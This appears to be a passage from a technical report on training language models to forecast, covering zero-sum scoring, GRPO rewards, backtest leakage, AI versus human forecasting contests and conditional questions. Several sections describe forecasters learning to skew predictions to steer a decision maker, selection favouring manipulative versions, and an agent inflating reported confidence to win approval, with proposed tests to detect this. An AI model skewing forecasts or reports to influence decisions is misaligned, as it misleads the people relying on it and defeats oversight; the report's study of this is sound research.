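Here s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper score such as the log score, p_i is forecaster i's forecast for the option taken, and n is the number of forecasters. The scores always add up to zero. An easy-to-predict option raises everyone's accuracy equally, so nobody gains by steering the decision maker towards it. If forecasters disagree about an option, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast, which Hudson calls an optimistic decision rule.

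The following table applies this rule, with the log score, to Othman and Sandholm's example. Forecasters A and B both know the true chances, and any report not mentioned is honest.

| Reports | Option taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both say option 1 has a 20% chance | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A says option 1 has a 20% chance | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
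| Only A says option 2 has a 60% chance | 2 | −0.253 | +0.253 |

When both understate option 1, neither gains, and B can earn 0.223 by telling the truth. So the joint lie isn't stable.

The proof generalises this. A forecaster who reports the truth about every option never expects a score below zero, because nobody can be more accurate than the truth on whichever option the decision maker takes. The scores add up to zero, so in any equilibrium (a set of reports that nobody would change alone) everyone expects exactly zero. If someone makes a bad option look better than the best one truly is, the decision maker takes an overrated option, and another forecaster could expect to score above zero by being honest about it. If someone understates the best option, another forecaster could report its true chance, and the optimistic decision maker would take it, so she would also expect to score above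 zero. Neither lie can therefore occur in equilibrium, and the decision maker takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it.

The optimism matters because a pessimistic decision maker would let one forecaster block the best option by predicting disaster, and nobody would ever test that prediction. Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a mild consistency condition. With more than two, it works only if the forecasters can cooperate or the decision maker adds some randomness. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve quasi-strict properness.

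The method gives only a weak incentive to be honest about the options not taken. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about them but usually lose nothing either. In the example, A can give option 2 any chance from about 8% to just under 50% without penalty. Below 8%, B could gain by exaggerating option 2 until the decision maker took it, because A's forecast would then be even less accurate than B's. The decision maker learns that option 1 is better and succeeds half the time, but the forecasts could put its advantage anywhere between almost nothing and 42 percentage points. A council weighing extra passengers against lost revenue needs to know the size of that advantage, or it could ask for forecasts of outcomes that already include the revenue.

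The decision maker can get honest forecasts for more options by randomising among options she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this doesn't require giving disastrous options a chance of being chosen. Hudson also offers a rule that rewards honesty about every option without randomising. The decision maker takes an option on which the forecasters disagree if there is one, and otherwise takes the best. In equilibrium the forecasters agree, so she takes the best option, but small errors in the forecasts are enough to make her choose almost at random.

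The options also have to be specific. If the council asks only about "a fare cut", a forecast can still influence how large a cut it makes. Listing every possible fare schedule would fix this but might create a thousand options. Hudson shows that the council can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining options with the other and still preserve the incentive to forecast honestly, so a thousand options need about ten comparisons.

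The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can again gain by lying. Suppose A believes that option 1 has a 50% chance of success and option 2 a 25% chance, while B knows nothing and gives 50% for everything. The decision maker averages their forecasts, and B's log score is −0.693 whatever happens. If A is honest, the decision maker takes option 1 and A expects to tie with B. If A instead gives option 1 a 20% chance, its average forecast falls to 35%, below option 2's 37.5%. The decision maker then takes option 2, and A expects to beat B by 0.131. More generally, each forecaster benefits when the decision maker takes options she knows more about than her rivals do. Using two copies of the same model reduces the difference in knowledge, but the beliefs the copies share may still be false.

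### A toy experiment

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small simulated world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the context. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually took the action that looked best given the model's forecasts. Hudson trained the models on the log score, using an algorithm that took account of how each change in a forecast would alter the decision. This setup deliberately created an incentive to manipulate the decision.

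Hudson trained one group of models on the ordinary objective and two groups on zero-sum objectives. One zero-sum group was scored against frozen copies that made identical forecasts. In the other, each model produced two slightly different forecasts through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and these were scored against each other.

The models with the ordinary objective became the most accurate on the actions the decision maker took. Their average accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, at which point the decision maker's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself because the worse a forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the decision maker from taking it. Both zero-sum groups became more accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

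In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Competition against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as ordinary training in which forecasts no longer affected decisions. Competition between the two dropout forecasts reduced it faster and further, and gave the decision maker better results. The findings held with Brier scores, averaged forecasts, more than two forecasters and prior training on historical data.

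The experiment shows that zero-sum training can work when forecasters differ slightly, a case the proofs do not cover. But it used no real data, and the manipulation arose because Hudson built a direct incentive for it into the training.

### Do models trained on past events learn to manipulate?

A language model's forecast about last year's fare vote cannot change the vote or the ridership that followed. If the model learns only from past cases like this, a proper score rewards it for accuracy and not for steering a council. Training this way removes the incentive to steer the decision that Hudson put into the toy world.

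Hudson describes several ways manipulation could still arise. A model might consider several possible forecasts and choose the one it expects to score best. If it knew that a council would act on its answer, it would take the council's reaction into account when choosing. Manipulation could also arise through generalisation. A model that reports what it believes and a model that reports whatever will score best give the same answers about past events, so training on those events can't distinguish them. They would differ only after deployment, when their forecasts start to affect decisions.

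Selection could also produce manipulation without any planning by the model. Suppose a company tries two versions of a forecaster in cities without a fuel price spike, where councils follow its advice. The honest version leads councils to cut fares and averages a log score of −0.61. The other happens to understate the benefits of cuts, so councils leave fares alone, and it averages −0.50. If the company keeps the version with the better record, it will keep the one that gives bad advice. This route seems the most likely in practice, because it is natural to compare versions by their live record.

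There are also reasons to expect less manipulation. A model that has learned to report probabilities may continue to do so, particularly if nobody is scoring it after deployment. Small distortions also don't improve the score unless they change the decision, so training that improves the model in small steps may never reach a distortion large enough to raise the score.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, found some evidence for this in simulations with small learning programs. Each program drew a ball from one of two urns and forecast how likely each urn was to be of the winning type. A decision maker always picked the urn with the better forecast. In most runs with a single program, the program learned to forecast honestly, even though lying would have earned more. In other runs, it learned to understate one urn's chances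 after drawing a promising ball from the other, which made the decision maker pick the urn the program had information about. The programs did not learn the corresponding lie after drawing an unpromising ball, because it had to be much larger.

When three programs forecast in turn, the first learned to overstate both urns' chances and earned most of the reward, while the later ones corrected its forecasts. The final forecasts were as accurate as those made when the decision maker sometimes picked the other urn at random. Unlike a language model trained on past events, these programs could affect the decisions during training.

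*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from real language models on a related problem, in which an AI agent reports its confidence in an action and needs approval to go ahead. The agent receives a Brier score for the report and an extra reward if it can act. Suppose approval requires 80% confidence and the agent believes it has a 70% chance of success. Reporting 80% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01, so it gains by exaggerating whenever acting is worth more than that. If the chance of approval instead rises steadily with reported confidence, a reward for acting one tenth as large as the weight on accuracy can inflate the report by five percentage points. Halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it.

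Lovén and colleagues tested these predictions in 540 configurations of a method that samples several answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The results strongly confirmed all five hypotheses, and the team repeated the finding on two more families of open-weights models. The experiment shows that selection can produce distorted reports from real models when the reward includes a stake in the decision. It does not show that a model scored only on accuracy would acquire such a stake, and it did not test conditional forecasts. Conditional forecasts are more vulnerable because a forecaster who talks a council out of a fare cut never has her forecast for the cut checked, whereas an overconfident agent in this experiment is scored on every task.

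A builder can reduce the risk by training on cases that the model could not have influenced and by not choosing between versions based on decisions they swayed. The builder can also test for manipulation directly by asking the model for the chance of growth with and without a fare cut, using two prompts. The prompts should be identical except that the model is told in one that the council will follow its forecast and in the other that a lottery will decide. If the forecast for the less predictable option is consistently lower when the council will follow it, the model's forecasts may be skewed to influence the decision.

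## How language models are trained to forecast, and how well they now do

Training on past cases removes the incentive to steer a decision. It is also the quickest way to train a forecaster, because the answers already exist. A language model learns only about events up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, so developers can ask it about something that happened later and grade the answer immediately. Nearly all of this work uses unconditional questions, on which the best AI systems are now roughly level with the best human forecasters.

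### From a news story to a training question

Forecasting sites have too few resolved questions to train a model well, so developers generate more from news articles. OpenForecaster, an open model with 8 billion parameters from late 2025, was trained this way. Its developers collected 248,000 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote up to three questions about each article, asking for a short answer such as the name of a country's next prime minister. A second model picked the best question and rewrote any wording that gave away the answer. The final set had about 52,000 questions, from 745,000 candidates. Without the rewriting, 40% of the questions contained their own answers. Training on these questions could make the model a worse forecaster, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

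The developers then freeze the evidence, which means saving what a forecaster could have read on the forecast date. For each question, OpenForecaster received up to five passages from a library of about a million articles, with no passage from the last month before the question resolved. Frozen evidence also allows a fair comparison between models of different ages. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents research 1,499 questions in October 2025. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro some weeks later, the researchers gave it GPT-5's research and told it that the date was still October.

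Questions written from old news have a bias that is hard to remove, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that closes early in 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025. But hardly anyone writes about a company after it closes, so a question generator that works from later news will probably never produce that question.

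Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch avoided this by writing their questions before the events. Their agents drafted 14,073 questions, and other agents rejected all but 1,499 as vague, trivial, duplicated or hard to resolve. In January 2026 another set of agents looked up the answers. An expert who checked 100 of the answers found four errors and judged that three questions should have been annulled. Metaculus, where people write the questions, annuls about 8%. The drawback is a wait of up to three months for each batch.

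### How the model learns from outcomes

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, often eight, and its reasoning and final probability vary because its choice of words is partly random. Once the outcome is known, each answer receives a proper score as its reward, based only on the final probability and not on the reasoning. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them.

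Suppose a model gives four answers to a question about ridership growth, which has a true chance of 30%. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the advantages are:

| Answer | Advantage if ridership grows | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.245 | +0.155 | +0.035 |
| 30% | −0.095 | +0.105 | +0.045 |
| 40% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 70% | +0.305 | −0.295 | −0.115 |

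If ridership grows, GRPO reinforces the 70% answer most, although it was the worst forecast. The correct answer gets the most reinforcement only on average over many similar questions, so developers need thousands of them.

The standard version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. This step spoils a proper score. Suppose the model's answers all lie close to the correct 30%. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast moves the reward by 2 × 0.7 times that change if ridership grows, and by only 2 × 0.3 times if it doesn't. The rewards are more spread out when ridership grows, so the division shrinks them more. Training then behaves as if the chance of growth were

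(0.3/0.7) / (0.3/0.7 + 0.7/0.3) = 0.16

As the answers fall towards 16%, the target falls further, and the model drifts towards 0%. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for questions with any number of possible answers. They also trained models with and without the division. With it, the model became overconfident. Its Brier and log scores got steadily worse, while its top answer was right about as often as before. Subtracting the average doesn't cause this problem, and forecasting developers now generally keep that step and drop the division.

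Questions without a fixed list of answers need another adjustment. OpenForecaster gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, reporting that probability honestly earns an expected reward of 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than the zero it gets for giving no real answer and setting q to 0. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" in 40% of samples. To fix this, OpenForecaster's training adds a reward for correct answers that doesn't depend on q, so the model still does best by reporting its true confidence.

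### Which scoring rule to use as the reward

Every proper score rewards honest probabilities, but models trained with different scores on a limited number of questions forecast differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the reward. They tested each version on 965 other questions. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

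| Reward | Brier loss | Log loss | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **0.513** | **0.043** | 0.741 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | 0.519 | 0.057 | **0.751** |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
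| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training with the log reward gave the best log loss and calibration, and training with the Brier reward gave the best Brier loss and ranking. All five rewards gave better results than no training. The differences between the best rewards are small, and each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions with three random seeds, small differences in overall score changed with the seed.

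The kind of error the models made was more stable. Forecasts from the model trained with the log reward had less random variation, while those from the model trained with the Brier reward used more of the information in the evidence. A council that asks for a single forecast would probably prefer the log reward, but someone who can average many forecasts might prefer the Brier reward because averaging reduces random variation. Beta(8,8) looks like a poor choice for policy questions, where the probabilities that matter are often small.

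### What training has achieved

OpenForecaster's developers tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025. It has 8 billion parameters but about matched models of more than 100 billion on both accuracy and Brier score. However, it was given its evidence. Ye and colleagues applied the same training method to GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weights model with 106 billion parameters, and had it do its own research. Its Brier loss fell from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but rose from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. After training, the model made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4, so it was forecasting from less evidence.

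AlphaBet, a method Ye and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a model to do research as well as to forecast. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searches a library of dated articles, reads some of them, runs calculations and reports its probabilities. It does this at several dates before each event resolves, seeing only what was available by each date, and gets a Brier reward every time. Using several dates per event turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 training tasks. All the events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

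In tests on events from March to May 2026, AlphaBet cut the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX. These losses add up the squared errors over all the possible answers and can reach 2, so they aren't comparable with the Brier losses for yes-or-no questions. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model with no special training in forecasting, scored 0.624 and 0.497 with the same tools.

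To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave the same readers the articles that each version had found. The trained model's articles lowered the readers' Brier loss by only 0.011 to 0.016 compared with the untrained model's. When the two models read the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities, not from finding better evidence. Training at several dates per event instead of one helped most with early forecasts. It lowered the Brier loss by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those within three days. AlphaBet was still well behind the crowd on Forecast-Dojo. On average, the crowd gave the outcome that occurred about one and a half times as much probability as AlphaBet did.

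A narrower subject can yield larger gains. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, used the log reward to train GPT-OSS-120B on 4,972 questions. Each question asked whether an index of supply disruption, for one country or product, would jump by an unusual amount the following month. The test was 452 questions from the four months after the training data ended:

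| Forecaster | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 |
| Constant forecast of the historical rate (about 15%) | 0.095 |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 |
| The same model before training | 0.143 |

GPT-5 scored worse than a forecast that gave every question the same probability. Jumps occurred in 10% of the test questions and in 9% of the tenth that GPT-5 rated most likely to have one, so its warnings were no better than chance. Of the tenth that the trained model rated most likely, 35% had a jump. These results are less certain than results from 452 questions would normally be, because a single shock can disrupt many products in the same month.

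### How a backtest flatters a model

In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened as if they were still in the future. Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes leakage through the evidence the model retrieves and through its training data.

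Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to keep later evidence out. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked about 390 resolved Metaculus questions on two search engines, fetching roughly 100 pages per question on Google and slightly fewer on DuckDuckGo. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. For 41% and 55%, a page gave the answer outright. They found four ways for this to happen:

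| Route | Question and cutoff | What the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| Someone updates an old page | Will North Korea launch another intercontinental missile before 2024? (November 2021) | A missile database first published in 2017, with launches listed up to 2023 |
| A sidebar shows current stories | The same question | A 2016 article beside a snippet about a launch in December 2023 |
| The page has a wrong date | Will another state join NATO before 2024? (November 2021) | A page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentions Finland joining in 2023 |
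| Something is missing | Will there be a US–Iran war by 2024? (October 2021) | A timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 with no war in it |

El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions for which a page gave the answer. Its Brier loss was 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the worst leaking pages. That improvement is three times the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash on Bosse and colleagues' questions. A builder can check for this problem by removing every suspect page and rerunning the test.

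Search results can leak later information even when every page is old, because today's search engine decides which pages to show. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became widely known only after the pandemic began. Developers can avoid this by searching a fixed collection of pages with simple word matching or an older search model, although the results may be less useful.

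Leakage through training data is harder to see. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the knowledge cutoff of one version of GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, because the visit was already expected in October. Using only events that happened after a model's release is safer. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned after the forecast date doesn't work, because models can't reliably date their own knowledge. It proposes breaking the model's reasoning into separate claims, dating each one and keeping only those from before the forecast date.

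A question's answer can also leak from the fact that the question can already be graded. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not have resolved yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another leaked their answers this way. The remedy is to keep only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whatever the answer. The order of training questions can also leak answers, since a question about who won an election reveals the answer to an earlier one about who would win the primaries.

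Backtests can overstate a model's skill even when no information leaks from the future. Forecasting sites publish forecasts alongside their questions, and a model may have read those forecasts and can repeat them. The risk is greatest when the test measures agreement with the crowd. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.5, but it scored the models on how close their forecasts were to market probabilities. The result therefore doesn't show that the small model would beat the market, or even that it would forecast outcomes better than Claude.

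Related questions also reward gambling. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions that all depend on one evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster gives 50% to each and has a Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who answers as if one candidate were certain to win has a loss of either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but tops the leaderboard half the time. On Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues treated all the questions about one event as a single case when calculating the margin of error, so that it reflected this kind of luck.

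### Against human forecasters

The cleanest way to test forecasts is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this to compare AI systems with superforecasters. An earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, a company that combines forecasts from several models after an automated search for evidence. It was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

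There are two serious objections to this finding. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that later answered different questions. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past.

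The other objection is that a tie between AI and humans on market questions could partly mean that both stayed near the market price they had been given. Dominus (2026) reanalysed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none did better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

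In Metaculus's FutureEval tournament, people and bots (AI programs that research and forecast without human help) answer the same questions during the same months, so comparing them needs no adjustment for time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring, when 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Points are the difference in log scores multiplied by 100, so a gap of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a gap of 0.26 points means 0.3% more.

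The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could really be ahead by as much as six. The tied team included only the best bots. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

AI systems have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which people and bots compete individually. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, reported that a bot had come third in the previous Cup, and estimated that the best AI systems would match the top professionals in about six months. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that by 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting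 company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places when the contest ended in September, and that no AI had won it before. Aldous's simulations showed that the winner of a contest may not be its most accurate forecaster, but luck is a less likely explanation when several AI systems finish near the top.

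None of these contests measures conditional forecasting. ForecastBench generates some questions from data series such as economic statistics and share prices and takes others from forecasting sites and markets, but neither kind is conditional by design. Metaculus reports overall scores for FutureEval and the Cup, which don't show how well anyone forecasts under a stated condition. The training sets also lack conditional questions. Turtel and colleagues' news questions are all about whether an event will happen by a certain date, and AlphaBet's are about which of several outcomes will occur.

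## Training on questions that carry a condition

A forecaster for the city council could learn from past votes on fares, much as existing models learn from past news. Nobody appears to have published such a model. Researchers have tested language models on joint questions and trained other kinds of model on scenarios, but no published work seems to have trained a language model on conditional or joint questions about real events. A builder would have to join parts that work elsewhere, some of them untested for this purpose:

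| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Collect dated decisions that could have gone either way | Proposal, since forecasting sites have written only small numbers of such questions by hand |
| Freeze the evidence before the decision | Established for ordinary questions, though a conditional question needs an earlier cutoff |
| Write a pair of questions, one per branch | Established for collecting forecasts, but untested for training |
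| Reward the branch that happened, or a joint question that always resolves | Proper in theory, but untested for training |
| Weight rare branches and cap the weights | Established in medical statistics, but untested here |
| Hold out unusual conditions for testing | Proposal |

### The nearest published work

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, made half of a set of 1,000 test questions by pairing ordinary ones. They asked for the probability of each of the four combinations of the two events, which together imply a conditional forecast. On these pairs, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier loss of 0.130, against 0.076 for superforecasters, a gap about twice the one on single questions. The superforecasters forecast only the separate events, and Karger and colleagues multiplied those forecasts as if the events were independent, which should understate human skill. Current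 models may do much better.

Pairing the benchmark's 6,435 questions from matching sources yields about 6.2 million joint questions, but most pairs are unrelated and would teach a model only to multiply the two probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a filter in which a language model scores each combination from 0 to 10 on whether it is worth asking about. Someone building a training set could reuse this filter, but would also have to check that one event is a decision and that it comes before the other.

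Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, trained a model on conditions that never occurred. The model forecasts series such as traffic volume from past values and a text about the future. In real data each history comes with only one such text, and they report that models trained on real data alone give much the same forecast whatever the text. They therefore paired histories with texts from other histories and trained the model to produce forecasts that fit the new texts. These pairs have no real outcome to compare the forecast with, so a second network scored how well the forecast matched the text.

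On the traffic data, this extra training raised the match with the borrowed texts from 78.1 to 78.6 on the second network's scale, but it also raised the average error under real conditions from 0.31 to 0.35. On another data set, the error barely changed. Such training can teach a model to react to a condition, but the size of the reaction comes from the second network's score for how well a forecast fits the text, not from observed outcomes.

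*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for language models. A developer would pick a past event and a date when its outcome was uncertain, then have a model write news articles as if the opposite had happened. The developer would sample events according to a model's forecast on that date, to limit how much the invented cases distort overall frequencies. Articles about an invented fare cut would reflect the writing model's assumptions about the effects of fare cuts, and training would pass on those assumptions, right or wrong.

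The missing outcomes are easier to get when a model's developers can carry out the action themselves. *Software World Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict the consequences of actions that its developers executed in software systems. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026), a language model learns to set policy in simulated economies, though it is rewarded for choosing good policies, not for forecasting. Developers can't try out real policies this way. *Policy4OOD* (2026) presents a model that learned from past policies on opioid overdoses, and describes the model's what-if comparisons as qualitative.

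### Building one item

Suppose a council's agenda, published on 7 October 2025, lists a proposal to cut all bus fares by a fifth for a year, with a vote on 14 October. Agendas are a better source than news stories because they list proposals before anyone knows which will pass. The builder can screen the proposals with the four conditions that FutureSearch sets for its decision forecasts. A separate model can estimate each proposal's chance of passing, so that the builder can drop those that are almost certain to pass or fail. Hand-written questions won't be enough. Metaculus planned only about 60 pairs for its Conditional Cup, while training sets for ordinary forecasting run from about a thousand questions to more than 50,000.

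The evidence should stop on 13 October. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes OpenForecaster, allowed evidence published up to a month before each question resolved, and Ye and colleagues kept that rule when they rebuilt the data set with 52,183 questions. The rule would be badly wrong here because, if the ridership question resolves in November 2026, it would admit almost a year of news from after the vote, including monthly passenger figures.

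The model could also find its own sources. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a model trained to search the web with filters meant to block anything published after each question's cutoff. Its loss was slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.5's (0.254 against 0.256). For a conditional item, the filters would need to use the date of the vote as the cutoff, and a fixed set of documents is easier to audit than filtered search.

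The pair then reads:

> (a) Suppose the council votes on 14 October to cut all fares by a fifth for a year. What is the probability that passengers make at least 10% more trips from November 2025 to October 2026 than in the twelve months before?
>
> (b) Suppose instead that it votes to keep today's fares for the year. What is the probability then?

Metaculus's conditional pairs have the same structure, and according to *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions*, the outcome can also be a number or a date. For training, the builder should write both branches from the agenda and set the 10% threshold using ridership data from before the vote.

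### The reward for two answers

Branch masking means rewarding only the forecast for the branch that happened. Suppose the evidence shows that fuel prices haven't spiked, so the true chances in the bus example are 30% with the cut and 20% without it, and the council has a 10% chance of cutting fares. Answer A gives 30% and 20%. Answer B exaggerates the effect and gives 50% and 10%. With the negative Brier score as the reward:

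| What happens | Probability | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, ridership grows 10% | 0.03 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Cut, it doesn't | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| No cut, ridership grows 10% | 0.18 | −0.64 | −0.81 |
| No cut, it doesn't | 0.72 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Average | | −0.165 | −0.178 |

Suppose the council cuts fares and ridership rises by 6%. A earns −0.09 and B earns −0.25. Subtracting their average, −0.17, gives advantages of +0.08 for A and −0.08 for B, so training makes answers like A more likely. An answer of 30% with the cut and 90% without it would have earned the same as A, because nobody can grade the second number.

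Asking about the two branches in separate prompts is safer. If one answer contains both numbers, training reinforces the whole answer, including the ungraded number. A model that habitually puts its second number 40 points below its first would then shift both after feedback on either one. With separate prompts, every answer about the ungraded branch receives the same reward of zero, so those answers don't change the model, and the builder can save money by not generating them.

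Training on conditional questions requires only small changes to existing training code. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes GRPO training with a log-score reward and four forecasts per event. *Forecasting with RL*, a training guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses 1,024 questions with 32 forecasts each, in steps of 16 questions, and reports that most of the improvement comes in the first pass. For conditional questions, a builder would add the condition to the prompt and leave out questions whose condition was not met.

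The alternative is to reward the four-way joint forecast, which always resolves. Its log score also covers the vote, so it can give a higher reward to the answer with the worse ridership forecast. Suppose A gives the cut a 10% chance and B gives it 20%. If the cut passes, A puts the chance that ridership won't grow 10% at 70%, and B puts it at 50%. After a cut without 10% growth, A's reward is ln(0.1 × 0.7) = −2.66 and B's is ln(0.2 × 0.5) = −2.30. B scores higher because it gave the cut a higher probability, although its ridership forecast was worse. This evens out over many items, but it adds noise. Asking about the vote in a separate question allows the two forecasts to be rewarded separately.

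### Rare branches

In the table above, B's 20-point error on the cut adds 0.004 to its average penalty, and its 10-point error on keeping fares adds 0.009. The error on the cut is twice as large but adds less than half as much, because nine councils in ten keep their fares.

A related imbalance appeared in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), where a model learned to forecast its own actions only from its successful attempts. Early in training on one benchmark, the model succeeded 52% of the time on tasks where the right response was to refuse and 8.9% of the time on tasks that required changing a database, so most of the examples it learned from were refusals.

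Inverse-probability weighting corrects the imbalance. In the example, a fare cut gets a weight of 10 and a decision to keep fares gets 1.11. The usual form of GRPO divides the advantages of a question's answers by the standard deviation of their rewards. Those answers all share one weight, so the division cancels it. The builder has to drop the division, which distorts proper scores even without the weights.

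Weights also do different jobs depending on the prompt. If the prompt gives fuel prices, the correct answer is 30% or 70%, with or without weights, and the weights only direct more training effort to rare cases. If the prompt omits fuel prices but the builder uses them to calculate the weights, the weights change the answer that earns the most. Capping them brings back some of the bias in return for less noise. For 24 fare cuts among 100 cities:

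| Largest weight allowed | Forecast that earns the most | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 57% | 24 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 21 |
| 5 | 43% | 16 |
| 10 (every weight in full) | 38% | 12 |

When the builder knows the common cause, putting it in the prompt is better than weighting the examples, because the model then trains on the right target without noisy weights. Where weights are necessary, they should come from a separate, fixed model. A model trained with weights based on its own forecast of the vote could reduce its penalties by giving every decision a high probability.

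### What the model learns

The model learns how likely Y is when X is observed, given the evidence in the prompt. This equals the probability of Y if we do X only if the decisions about X were effectively random once that evidence is known. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of negotiators who concede when they already expect agreement. A model can learn from them that agreement follows concessions without learning whether a concession would make agreement more likely.

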